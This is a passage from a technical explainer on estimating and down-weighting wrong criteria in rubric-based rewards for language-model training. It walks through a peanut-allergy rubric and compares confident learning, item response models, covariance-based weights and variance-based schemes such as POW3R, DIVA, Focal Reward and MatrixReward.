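Applying the same error rate to every criterion doesn't change the rewards. With $e$ at 10%, every criterion in the peanut rubric keeps 80% of its points, and so does the total, so A still scores 0.75 and B 0.85. The method can help only if error rates differ between kinds of criteria that occur in the same rubric. For example, learning that legal criteria are wrong twice as often as financial ones wouldn't change any reward in a rubric that contains only legal criteria.

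Suppose that 40% of accepted criteria about timing are wrong, compared with 5% of all others. (If about 114 of the 800 accepted criteria concerned timing, these rates would produce the 80 wrong ones in the example.) C4 is the only timing criterion in the peanut rubric. It keeps 20% of its points and the others keep 90%:

| Criterion | Author's points | Assumed error rate | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
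| C1: eczema or egg allergy raises the risk | 5 | 5% | 4.5 |
| C2: medical evaluation first | 4 | 5% | 3.6 |
| C3: no whole nuts | 3 | 5% | 2.7 |
| C4: wait until age three | 5 | 40% | 1.0 |
| C5: keep giving peanut | 3 | 5% | 2.7 |

Response A earns 13.5 of 14.5 points and B earns 11.8, so A leads by 0.117, whereas the plain sum put B ahead by 0.10. A leads whenever the estimated error rate for timing advice is above 23%, because C4 is then worth less than C5's 2.7 points, so the estimate doesn't have to be accurate. But 23% is almost four times the 6% of expert criteria that independent reviewers object to overall, so criteria about timing advice would have to be wrong unusually often.

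The weights also reduce the reward for correct timing advice, which is assumed to make up 60% of the group. Suppose the author had written C4 correctly, as advice to introduce peanut at four to six months, and that A gives this advice and B doesn't. A would lead by 0.40 under the plain sum, but by only 0.255 with the same weights as before. The policy would still learn to give the right advice, but the gap would be more than a third smaller.

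Narrow kinds of criteria are more likely to isolate a real problem, but they contain fewer criteria. Even if a team knew exactly which of 20 sampled criteria were wrong, an estimated error rate of 10% would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, and the weight would have a standard error of 0.13. A team that tries many groupings will also find some kinds that look unreliable by chance, so it should choose the kinds before looking at the estimates.

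Small groups cause a second problem with the thresholds. If reviewers reject 6% of criteria, a kind with 50 criteria will have about three rejections, too few to average into a reliable threshold. The team could use common thresholds for all criteria and then count each kind separately. But common thresholds make sense only if reviewers catch wrong criteria about equally well in every kind. Reviewers may miss far more errors on a topic where the standard training is out of date.

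### How accurate the estimates are

An estimated rate can be right even when many of the individual flags are wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, explain this with an identity. Precision is the share of flagged labels that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags. If the estimated rate is the share of labels flagged, then

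$$\text{estimated rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

If the number of wrong labels a method misses equals the number of correct labels it flags, its recall equals its precision and its estimate of the error rate is exact, even if many of its flags are mistaken. On photos of food with labels taken from web searches, confident learning estimated that 19.8% of labels were wrong, close to the true 19.2%, but fewer than half of the labels it flagged were wrong. This is a good reason to use the estimated rate as a weight instead of deleting the flagged criteria.

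Li and colleagues compared confident learning with their own method, which uses a trained model's gradients to look for wrong labels. The table gives some of their results for confident learning. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photos in 10 and 100 categories.

| Data and type of error | Truly wrong | Estimated wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labels from one person per photo | 16.5% | 14.4% | 0.94 |
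| CIFAR-10, labels moved to a similar category | 20.1% | 17.4% | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, labels changed at random | 19.7% | 22.9% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 34.7% | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, labels moved to a similar category | 39.9% | 47.4% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 0% | 4.6% | – |

In the five tests with human labels, confident learning's estimates were between 70% and 87% of the true error rate. This is probably because people make errors to which the model also assigns high probability, and experts reviewing criteria may do the same. Across eleven tests, Li and colleagues' method flagged labels more precisely, but confident learning's estimates were closer to the true rate on average (93% of it, compared with 74%).

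The last row of the table may matter most for rubrics. The method estimated that 4.6% of CIFAR-100's original labels were wrong, although the test treats them all as correct. The estimate for CIFAR-10, which has ten easier categories, was only 0.3%. Only 2% or 3% of expert criteria seem to contradict a published guideline, so false alarms at the CIFAR-100 rate would outnumber the real errors. The rate for rubrics would depend on how well a model can tell right criteria from wrong ones.

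Northcutt and colleagues' own tests also show that many flags are mistaken. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, their main variant found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. They also hand-checked 500 flagged photos from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and found that 58% had a wrong label, a second valid label or an overlap between categories.

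When confident learning was applied to Amazon reviews with a simple word-based model, most flags looked reasonable, except on sarcastic reviews that the model misclassified. An unusual but correct criterion could cause similar false flags.

Other detectors often find more of the wrong labels than confident learning does. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) let each method flag as many labels as were wrong and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of labels moved to one particular other category, the usual variants of confident learning missed 38% to 63%. The most consistent method in the benchmark missed 18%. It averages a model's predictions over all of its training, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average for any other label.

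Reviewed criteria have only two labels, accept and reject, so the benchmark's two-label datasets are closer to them in form. In both datasets, 20% of the labels were changed at random. On a credit-fraud dataset with 1,107 training examples, about as many as the 1,000 criteria in the worked example, confident learning missed about 36% of the wrong labels, and the averaging method missed 11%. On a mushroom dataset with 5,898 examples, confident learning missed between 1% and 5%.

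Out-of-sample predictions may be part of the difficulty on the smaller dataset, since each model trains on less data. The simplest variant missed only 13% on that dataset when the model had trained on all the labels, including those it was checking. Pickler and colleagues found that out-of-sample predictions don't consistently improve detection, but they measured only which labels each method flagged. A method that flags labels poorly can still estimate the error rate well.

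Rejected criteria are also a minority, and a model may be less confident about them for that reason alone. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* with an artificial dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the examples and each class has five wrong labels. A detector that used the model's raw confidence gave its ten lowest trust scores to examples from the small class.

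Calibrating the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right, produced flags in both classes. It also improved detection overall on the study's 19 text and tabular datasets. Confident learning's separate thresholds already correct for some of this imbalance, but a rubric team should still calibrate its model. Otherwise, too many rejections could look mistaken, and the team would overestimate how many correct criteria its reviewers had deleted.

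None of these tests used rubric criteria. A model can often recognize a mislabelled photo from the photo itself, but the text of C4 doesn't show that the advice is out of date. A language model might know this from its earlier training, but further training on reviewers' decisions could still teach it to predict that they would accept C4.

### When the model learns the mistake

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages sorted into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against written definitions, and the project lead reviewed every rejection and doubtful case. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, many in the same way.

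The errors followed patterns. Memos made up 84% of the pages that the team moved out of the letter category. A model trained on such labels learns to classify these memos as letters, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels and confident learning can detect few of the errors. The best published model matches 98.8% of the labels. If about one label in ten is wrong, the model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach conclude that automated methods could not establish the error rate and that people had to check the pages.

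If reviewers have accepted advice to delay introducing peanut in dozens of allergy rubrics, a model trained on their decisions will learn to predict that they accept it. The estimated error rate for timing advice could then be close to zero, and C4 would keep nearly all its points. A low estimate is weak evidence that a kind of criterion is reliable, because reviewers who keep making the same mistake can also produce one. A high estimate is more informative, since it shows at least that reviewers have treated similar criteria differently.

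The same audit supports the idea that error rates can differ a great deal between groups, with rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. It also suggests that checking a sample is a simpler way to estimate them. Before checking every page, the team checked a sample of 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated that 8.1% of labels were wrong, not counting pages with more than one valid label. The full check of the training pages found 9.0%.

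A rubric team could do the same on a smaller scale by having a specialist check 100 accepted criteria of each kind against guidelines and trial results. The estimated error rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the true rate were 40%, and about 2 if it were 5%, so a difference like the one assumed for the peanut rubric would be obvious. The specialist could correct the wrong criteria in the sample, and the team would need the $1-2e$ weight only for unchecked criteria. Unlike a model trained on past reviews, a specialist who looks up the evidence can also find mistakes that all the reviewers share.

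## Estimating reliability from patterns of verdicts

Checking a sample of criteria takes a specialist's time, whereas training produces verdicts anyway. A step with 32 prompts, eight responses per prompt and ten criteria per rubric produces 2,560 verdicts. Several methods use these verdicts to estimate how reliable each criterion is, based on the idea that a criterion is suspect if better responses tend to fail it.

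### Wrongly keyed exam questions

The idea comes from test theory, the statistics of exams. Suppose the answer key lists the wrong option for one multiple-choice question. Students who know the subject choose the right option and lose the mark, while some weaker students choose the keyed option and gain it. Examiners can detect this through item analysis, in which they compare how often strong and weak students got the mark, judging strength by the rest of the exam. A sound question gives a positive difference between the strong students' rate and the weak students' rate. If 20% of the top quarter got the mark and 35% of the bottom quarter did, the difference is −0.15, and a negative difference is a reason to recheck the key.

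With rubrics, criteria replace the questions and responses replace the students. A criterion's discrimination is how strongly the chance of meeting it rises with response quality. Suppose an early policy often omits some of the peanut warnings. If 20% of the responses that meet most of the other criteria advise waiting until age three, as C4 requires, compared with 60% of the responses that meet few of the others, the difference for C4 is 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40.

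C4 shows this pattern only if responses that are good in other ways also tend to get the timing right. Long responses cover more points, so they are more likely to meet any criterion, including a wrong one. If long responses often add the outdated advice, C4 could have positive discrimination.

The sign is also hard to estimate from a few responses. If a correct criterion has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, its estimated correlation would be negative about one time in four with eight responses, one in seven with 15, and one in fifty with 48. These figures come from the usual approximation, which is rough for yes-or-no verdicts. Deleting every criterion with a negative estimate in a single response group would therefore lose a lot of correct signal.

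### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Item analysis measures a test-taker's strength by a total score that may include wrong questions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates raters' accuracy and the unknown answers together. A simple version starts with the majority answer for each case and counts how often each rater disagrees with it. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

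An example with three raters shows why this can work. Suppose they classify responses as good or bad, err independently, and are equally accurate on both kinds. If rater $k$ is right with probability $p_k$, let $c_k=2p_k-1$, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a guesser, and negative for someone who is usually wrong. Raters $k$ and $l$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

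$$m_{kl}=p_kp_l+(1-p_k)(1-p_l)=\frac{1+c_kc_l}{2}$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of responses, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products $c_kc_l$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $c_1^2=0.48\times0.32/0.24=0.64$. If $c_1$ is 0.8, the three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. But $c_1=-0.8$ fits equally well, and would mean they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Choosing between these answers requires an assumption, usually that most raters are right more than half the time.

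We can treat each criterion as a rater whose verdict is a vote on whether the response is good. Then $c$ is positive for a right criterion, zero for an irrelevant one, and negative for a reversed one. This analysis assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, that among equally good responses, meeting one criterion doesn't make meeting another more or less likely, and that most of the criteria are sound.

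Dawid and Skene's method also needs enough responses. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined five model judges' ratings of news summaries. With 1,600 summaries, the Dawid and Skene scores correlated at 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own method still reached 0.550 with 50 summaries. On a five-point scale, Ahn's method estimates five numbers per judge, while Dawid and Skene's estimates a table of 25 probabilities. Yes-or-no verdicts leave little room for such a reduction, because each criterion has only two error rates to estimate.

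### Using inferred quality as the reward

Item response theory, a later branch of test theory, models the chance that a student of a given ability answers each question correctly. Yazdani and colleagues use it to turn verdicts into a reward. Each response $j$ has an unknown quality $z_j$. Each criterion $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$, and the probability that the response meets it is

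$$P_{ij}=\Phi\big(a_i(z_j-b_i)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. Higher discrimination makes the curve steeper, so the criterion separates responses just below that level from those just above it more sharply.

If the verdicts are independent given quality, the probability of a response's whole pattern is the product over its criteria:

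$$L(z_j)=\prod_i P_{ij}^{\,v_{ij}}(1-P_{ij})^{1-v_{ij}}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if response $j$ meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. (For a pitfall, 1 means that the response avoids it.) The model also assumes that quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The reward is the most probable quality given the verdicts:

$$R_j=\arg\max_z\left[\log L(z)-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

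This reward doesn't use the points the rubric's author assigned. A wrong criterion gets no extra influence from being worth 10 points, but a critical warning loses the priority the author gave it.

The table applies the formula to the peanut rubric. It gives C1, C2 and C3 a difficulty of −1, sets $\sigma$ to 1, and uses a discrimination of 1 unless stated otherwise. C5 always has a difficulty of 0.

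| Assumed parameters of C4 | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0, the same as C5 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Difficulty 2, much harder than C5 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Difficulty 0, discrimination 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

Low discrimination gives C4 almost no weight and puts the better response, A, ahead. High difficulty has the opposite effect, because meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality than meeting an easy one. This is a problem when the policy's responses are more accurate than the rubric. A policy that rarely gives the outdated advice rarely meets C4, so the model can wrongly treat C4 as a hard criterion that only the best responses meet.

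A wrong criterion causes a different problem when most responses meet it. If a response of a given quality has a 90% chance of meeting a criterion, failing it moves the estimate of its quality nine times as strongly as meeting it does. A policy that nearly always advises waiting would therefore make C4 look easy, and the model would sharply lower its estimate for a rare response that gives the correct advice and so fails C4.

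Yazdani and colleagues train a small network to predict each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion. At every training step, they infer the quality of the new responses and then adjust the network to make the observed verdicts more probable, alternating between the two sets of unknowns as Dawid and Skene's method does. The network can also apply what it has learned to criteria in new rubrics, so its estimates don't depend only on eight responses.

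### The signal-to-noise theorem

The main theoretical argument for this approach concerns how well a score separates responses of slightly different quality. Let $T$ be any score computed from the verdicts. Its signal-to-noise ratio at quality $z$ is the squared rate at which its average rises with quality, divided by its variance:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_T(z)=\frac{\left(\frac{d}{dz}\mathbb{E}[T\mid z]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(T\mid z)}\le\sum_i I_i(z),\qquad I_i(z)=\frac{a_i^2\,\phi(u_i)^2}{P_i(1-P_i)}$$

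Here $u_i=a_i(z-b_i)$, $P_i=\Phi(u_i)$, and $\phi$ is the normal density. The Fisher information $I_i$ measures how much we learn about quality from a verdict on criterion $i$. It is highest, at about $0.64a_i^2$, when the criterion's difficulty equals the response's quality, and it approaches zero when the criterion is far too easy or far too hard.

Only the likelihood score, $S(z)=\frac{d}{dz}\log L(z)$, and rescaled versions of it reach the bound. This follows because the rate at which $T$'s average rises equals the covariance of $T$ and $S$, the variance of $S$ is the total information, and a squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances.

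A sum of points reaches the bound only if the points are proportional to $a_i\phi(u_i)/[P_i(1-P_i)]$. These ideal points change with quality, so if two criteria have different parameters, no fixed set of points is best at every quality level. The reward uses the same likelihood but also depends on the prior and on the curvature of the log-likelihood. The theorem therefore supports the reward but does not prove that it is optimal.

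Ideal points can be only modestly better than equal points, but giving a criterion the wrong sign does a lot of harm. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with discriminations of 2 and 1, both at the difficulty where they are most informative. Equal points reach 90% of the bound. If the weaker criterion is reversed, with a discrimination of −1, equal points reach only 10%. Dropping it reaches 80%, and making it a penalty half the size of the other criterion's points reaches 100%. A reversed criterion is therefore as informative as a correct one if we know it is reversed.

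### Results in training

Yazdani and colleagues compared their item-response reward with ordinary GRPO on a sum of points, using four datasets and Qwen3.5-4B as the policy. Their main measure, the percentage of criteria that responses meet, averaged over the datasets, was 73.4 for GRPO and 75.1 for the item-response reward. Most of the gain came from medical and science prompts.

Each condition had only one training run, so the reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs. The gain didn't carry over to two other policies. The item-response reward scored 0.2 points lower than GRPO with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On two outside benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA, the gains were between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

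Most of the 1.7 points probably came from the text-based estimates. When the team set all discriminations to 1 and took difficulties from the observed pass rates, the policy did about as well as with ordinary GRPO. With a network that took the criteria's text as input but stayed fixed during training, the score was 74.6. Updating the network added the last 0.5 points.

Estimating discriminations barely improved predictions of verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues predicted each verdict from the others and measured how well the predictions ranked the actual outcomes, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The full model averaged 79.5%, and a version with every discrimination fixed at 1 averaged 79.4%. If criteria in these datasets differ much in reliability, the network captured little of that difference.

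On medical and science prompts, the policy scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO on medium, hard and very hard criteria. The gain is useful when a criterion is hard because it requires specialist knowledge. But a reversed criterion also looks hard if the starting policy already behaves correctly, and learning to meet it counts as progress in the evaluation.

The method also reduces the amount of judging needed. When the judge assessed only the half of the criteria with the most Fisher information, the result was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. This selection depends on the same estimated parameters, so it doesn't remove wrong criteria.

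### What the noise tests measure

In their corruption tests, Yazdani and colleagues also tried the item-response reward. They fitted the difficulty and discrimination of each rubric's criteria directly to that rubric's verdicts. The table compares this reward with the plain share of criteria met, at a corruption level of 0.20. The differences are in cosine similarity to the advantages without corruption, multiplied by 100.

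| Verdicts corrupted | Item-response reward compared with the plain share |
|---|---|
| Subsets of the criteria, four kinds of error | 1.3 to 5.1 higher |
| A fixed 30% of the criteria | 3.0 to 7.0 higher, depending on the dataset |
| All criteria, symmetric errors | 0.8 to 1.2 lower |
| Lenient errors that follow response length | 0.8 to 1.2 lower |

When errors affect only some criteria, those criteria agree less with the rest, so the model can give them lower discrimination. If symmetric errors affect all criteria equally, no criterion should get less weight than the others, so the model's estimates add some noise without improving the weights.

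Lenient errors are harder to detect when they are more common in longer responses, because they then affect many criteria in the same responses. A judge that is too generous to long responses will mark them as meeting more criteria, just as it would if they were better. This probably explains why the model did worse than a plain average.

These tests simulate judge error, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong criteria. A criterion with some random wrong verdicts still tracks quality, but less closely. It resembles an irrelevant criterion more than a reversed one, and the results suggest that the model could reduce the influence of irrelevant criteria. Flipping all the verdicts on a criterion would have tested C4 more closely. The length test is the closest to a case where several criteria rest on the same belief, and the model gave no protection there. The comparison also treats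 the original criteria as correct, so any wrong ones are part of the standard it measures against.

The model did help with ordinary inconsistency in the judge. When the judge scored the same responses again, the share of response pairs that stayed separated and in the same order was 5.4 percentage points higher with the model than with a sum of points.

### Why a reversed criterion stays positive

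Yazdani and colleagues require every discrimination to be positive. Reversing the signs of all qualities, difficulties and discriminations leaves every probability $\Phi(a_i(z_j-b_i))$ unchanged, so without some rule of this kind, the model could rank the worst response first and fit the verdicts just as well. But their rule also means that meeting a criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same. The model can give C4 almost no influence by setting its discrimination near zero, but it can't penalize responses for meeting C4, even if C4 is reversed.

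The training objective limits even muting, because its penalty on $(\log a_i)^2$ pulls each discrimination towards 1. Ahn also allows only positive values but uses a different prior, the horseshoe, which can shrink an uninformative judge's discrimination almost to zero while leaving the others large. This prior might mute reversed criteria more effectively, though nobody seems to have tried it on rubrics.

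Keeping one criterion positive would be enough to fix the direction. A team could choose one it has checked carefully, such as the warning about whole nuts, and let the others take either sign. However, its verdicts would have to vary between responses, and estimating each sign reliably would take far more than eight responses.

CalibratedRubric, Chen and colleagues' system for selecting criteria to compare models, uses the sign of a criterion's discrimination in its theory. It fits a similar model to each system's verdicts and keeps only criteria whose estimated discrimination is above zero. Chen and colleagues explain that discrimination distinguishes a criterion that only the strongest system meets from one that only the weakest meets, while a simple check for variation does not. This is item analysis with AI systems in place of students, and it would remove C4 if the better systems gave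 the current advice.

However, the fitting procedure in their experiments also forces discrimination to be positive, with a prior that puts 95% of the values between about 0.4 and 2.7, so the sign check appears to have had nothing to remove. In five of six groups of data, a simpler model in which every criterion has the same discrimination did better on standard measures of fit. Those groups contained as few as six systems, which is too few to estimate discrimination separately for each criterion.

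The experiments show that the model can shorten a rubric. On financial decision tasks, it needed 49 criteria to reproduce the systems' ranking to the target accuracy, while random selection needed 131. The reference ranking came from a separate half of the criteria, so mistakes that recur in both halves would count as correct. The result therefore doesn't show that the selected criteria were right.

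### Criteria that repeat one belief

Item response models assume that verdicts on different criteria are independent once the response's quality is known, but rubrics often contain near-duplicates. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording showed redundancy that quality didn't explain, and did so 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more often than chance would produce. If two criteria both reward delaying the introduction of peanut, the reward counts the same mistaken belief twice.

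Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks*, reduce the weight of overlapping criteria. They treat each criterion as a weak vote on which of two responses is better. Let $\mu_i$ be how strongly criterion $i$ favours the better response on average, and let $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ be the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, which records how much they vary and how often they err together. With weights $\mathbf{w}$, the probability that the rubric picks the wrong response is at most

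$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{2\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{w}}\right)$$

If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ were known, the best weights would be proportional to $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Estimating it requires labelled pairs, so Shen and colleagues assume instead that the criteria are equally informative after a transformation that removes their correlations. This gives the weights

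$$\mathbf{w}\propto\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. They estimate the covariance from unlabelled responses.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal variances. Two of them, C4 and a criterion against giving peanut in the first year, have a correlation of 0.8. The third, C5, is uncorrelated with both. The first two each get a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+0.8}\approx0.75$, and C5 gets 1. The outdated belief then accounts for 60% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weights, so the formula removes only part of the duplication. In general, a belief stated in $n$ perfectly correlated criteria counts $\sqrt n$ times as much as one stated once.

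The formula can also increase the weight of a reversed criterion. Suppose two right criteria have a correlation of 0.5 because good responses meet both, and a reversed criterion has a correlation of −0.5 with each. The formula then gives each right criterion 29% of the weight and the reversed one 41%. This happens because covariance estimated from unlabelled responses includes agreement that comes from real quality, and the formula discounts that agreement as if it were duplication. Shen and colleagues' derivation excludes this case by assuming that every criterion favours the better response at least slightly.

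They tested the weights on rubrics written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of response pairs on which the rubric picked the preferred response. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, and PPE has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

| Weights | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
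| Chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Based on covariance | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Covariance-based weights beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points and beat weights chosen by a model by about one point. On JudgeBench, a difference of 0.9 points is only about three pairs, but the results on the larger PPE benchmark agree. Policies trained with covariance-based weights scored higher on a general benchmark than those trained with equal weights, by 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gains were 1.6 and 1.7 points. The policies were trained with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of each criterion's weight still mattered when few criteria varied.

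These results support reducing overlap in model-written rubrics, where the average number of criteria grew from about seven to twenty during generation. A rubric of twenty criteria has 190 pairwise correlations, and eight responses to one prompt are far too few to estimate them. If a criterion gets the same verdict on every response, its variance is zero and the covariance matrix in the formula has no inverse. A team therefore needs to collect a larger and more varied set of responses or adjust the covariance matrix.

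### When verdicts can't identify the error

Responses A and B differ only in that A meets C5 and B meets C4. In a group made up only of responses like these two, the verdicts on C4 and C5 are always opposite. A is better if C4 is reversed and C5 is right, and B is better if C5 is reversed and C4 is right. Both explanations fit every verdict, so no one can tell from the verdicts alone which is true.

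More responses like these would not help, because each one repeats the same pattern. A model with positive discriminations, in which meeting each criterion becomes more likely as quality rises, would not help either. It can't produce a negative correlation between the two verdicts, and it could fit them equally well by treating either criterion as uninformative. Only the text that the network processes, or other criteria whose verdicts vary, could favor one criterion over the other.

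The earlier group of eight has the same problem, though its pattern is different. Its verdicts on C4 and C5 are uncorrelated, so they don't even suggest that the criteria conflict.

Such cases become more common as the policy improves. The premise that most criteria are sound has to hold among the criteria whose verdicts still vary across responses, and in typical response groups more than half of the criteria don't vary. Four of the five peanut criteria are right, but once C1, C2 and C3 are saturated, only one of the remaining two is right. A mostly sound rubric can therefore fail the premise late in training, when a wrong criterion has the most influence.

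The estimates become misleading when several of the varying criteria rest on the same outdated belief. Suppose three of them reward advice to delay peanut, each in different words, and only C5 is based on the current evidence. Responses that follow the old guideline meet all three, so the model rates them as high quality. C5 then looks like a wrongly keyed question, because the responses rated highest tend to fail it. Item analysis would flag C5 for removal, and the item-response model would give it little or no weight.

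In the three-rater example, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% produce the same patterns of agreement as accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, and assuming that the majority is sound leads to the wrong choice between them. Covariance-based weights would reduce the influence of the three repeated criteria, but those criteria would still outweigh C5 unless C5 had a large weight of its own.

Settling the direction requires some information from outside the rubric. Shen and colleagues get it by comparing responses from a strong model, GPT-4o, with those from a weaker one, Llama 3 8B, and they discard criteria that favour the weaker model. This filter would remove C4 if GPT-4o gave the current advice and the weaker model advised waiting, but it wouldn't help if both gave the same advice. It could also remove a correct criterion that the stronger model happened to fail. Shen and colleagues warn that the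 filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend turning it off in such areas or using several strong models. They did not measure how much the filter contributes by itself.

A specialist could instead rank a few pairs of responses without looking at the rubric. Suppose that, when a criterion separates two responses, it favours the better one 70% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is reversed. Suppose also that 90% of criteria are right and the rest are reversed. If C4 favours the response the specialist ranked lower in three independent pairs, the probability that C4 is valid falls from 0.90 to 0.41. The arithmetic is the same as for votes from experts who are right 70% of the time. But each ranked pair is evidence about every criterion that separates the two responses, so a specialist may need to make fewer judgments than a panel that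 votes on each criterion.

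## Weighting criteria by how well they separate responses

Verdicts also show which criteria still separate the responses in a group, and so which ones the policy can currently learn from. Four methods from 2026 give more weight to these criteria, or to ones that the policy still often fails. They are meant to speed up learning, and they mostly assume that the rubric is right.

The assumption matters because an informative criterion may be wrong. A criterion is informative in a response group if its verdicts differ between responses, whether or not meeting it makes a response better. C4 is wrong, but when half the responses advise waiting until age three, it is as informative as a yes-or-no criterion can be.

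### Four rules and their results

POW3R, which Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, propose, starts from the author's points. After each pass over the data, it measures the standard deviation $s_i$ of the verdicts on criterion $i$ and compares it with $\bar s$, the average for criteria in the same category, such as accuracy or completeness. It then multiplies the points by a factor that moves gradually towards

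$$\mathrm{clip}_{[0.67,\,1.5]}\left(\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{s_i}{\bar s}\right)$$

Under POW3R, every category keeps an equal share of the reward. On the hard part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 32.7 with POW3R, 30.5 with equal category shares alone and 29.6 with a plain sum, averaged over three runs. POW3R came first in 24 of 30 comparisons across two datasets and several outside benchmarks. It was also faster, needing 166 steps in one setting to reach a validation score that both fixed-weight rewards needed 581 steps to reach.

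*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) introduces DIVA, which weights each checklist item by the variance of its scores across the responses. The paper reports an 11.8% improvement in win rate with Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, favour criteria with room to improve. Let $P_i$ be the average score on criterion $i$ as a fraction of the maximum, with high-reward responses counting for more. Leaving out a small smoothing constant, the new weight is proportional to

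$$w_i(1-P_i)^{\gamma}$$

The experiments use $\gamma=2$, so a criterion at 0.5 keeps a quarter of its points before rescaling and one at 0.9 keeps a hundredth. The better of Focal Reward's two versions beat the strongest fixed rule in all 18 combinations of three models and six benchmarks, with average gains of 1.38 to 2.50 points.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, have the judge compare every pair of responses on each criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. With $\sigma_k$ for the standard deviation of the rescaled win rates on criterion $k$ and $\rho_{kl}$ for the correlation between two criteria, the weight is proportional to

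$$d_k=\sigma_k\sum_{l\ne k}(1-\rho_{kl})$$

The sum is meant to reduce the weight of criteria that repeat each other. MatrixReward then combines these weights with those assigned when the rubric was written. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks with the full method and 60.24 with the original weights alone. The same model judged responses in both training and evaluation, which may inflate all the scores.

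These gains don't always appear in other researchers' experiments. In the MatrixReward tests, POW3R averaged 52.98, below ordinary GRPO's 54.77. Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R earned more of the available points than GRPO on their four datasets (74.7% versus 73.8%), but DIVA earned fewer (73.1%). They ran each condition once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

### One outdated answer from a capable policy

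Suppose a capable policy answers the parent's question about peanut eight times. Seven responses meet C1, C2, C3 and C5 and don't advise waiting. The eighth advises waiting and leaves out the medical evaluation (C2) and the advice to keep giving peanut (C5). Under the author's points, the seven good responses score 0.75 and the eighth scores 0.65, so the update still favors the good responses despite C4.

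The table shows the result of applying each rule to this group, assuming that the rubric is a single POW3R category, that DIVA's weights depend only on variance, and that MatrixReward counts a pair with equal verdicts as a tie.

| Rule | C4's share of the weight on criteria that vary | Responses with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Author's points | 42% | the seven good ones |
| POW3R | 42% | the seven good ones |
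| DIVA | 33% | the seven good ones |
| MatrixReward | 43% | the eighth |
| Focal Reward | nearly all | the eighth |

POW3R and DIVA do no harm here. The verdicts on C2, C4 and C5 all split seven to one, so they have the same spread, and neither rule gives C4 more weight than the other two. POW3R widens the gap in favour of the good responses from 0.10 to 0.12, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change.

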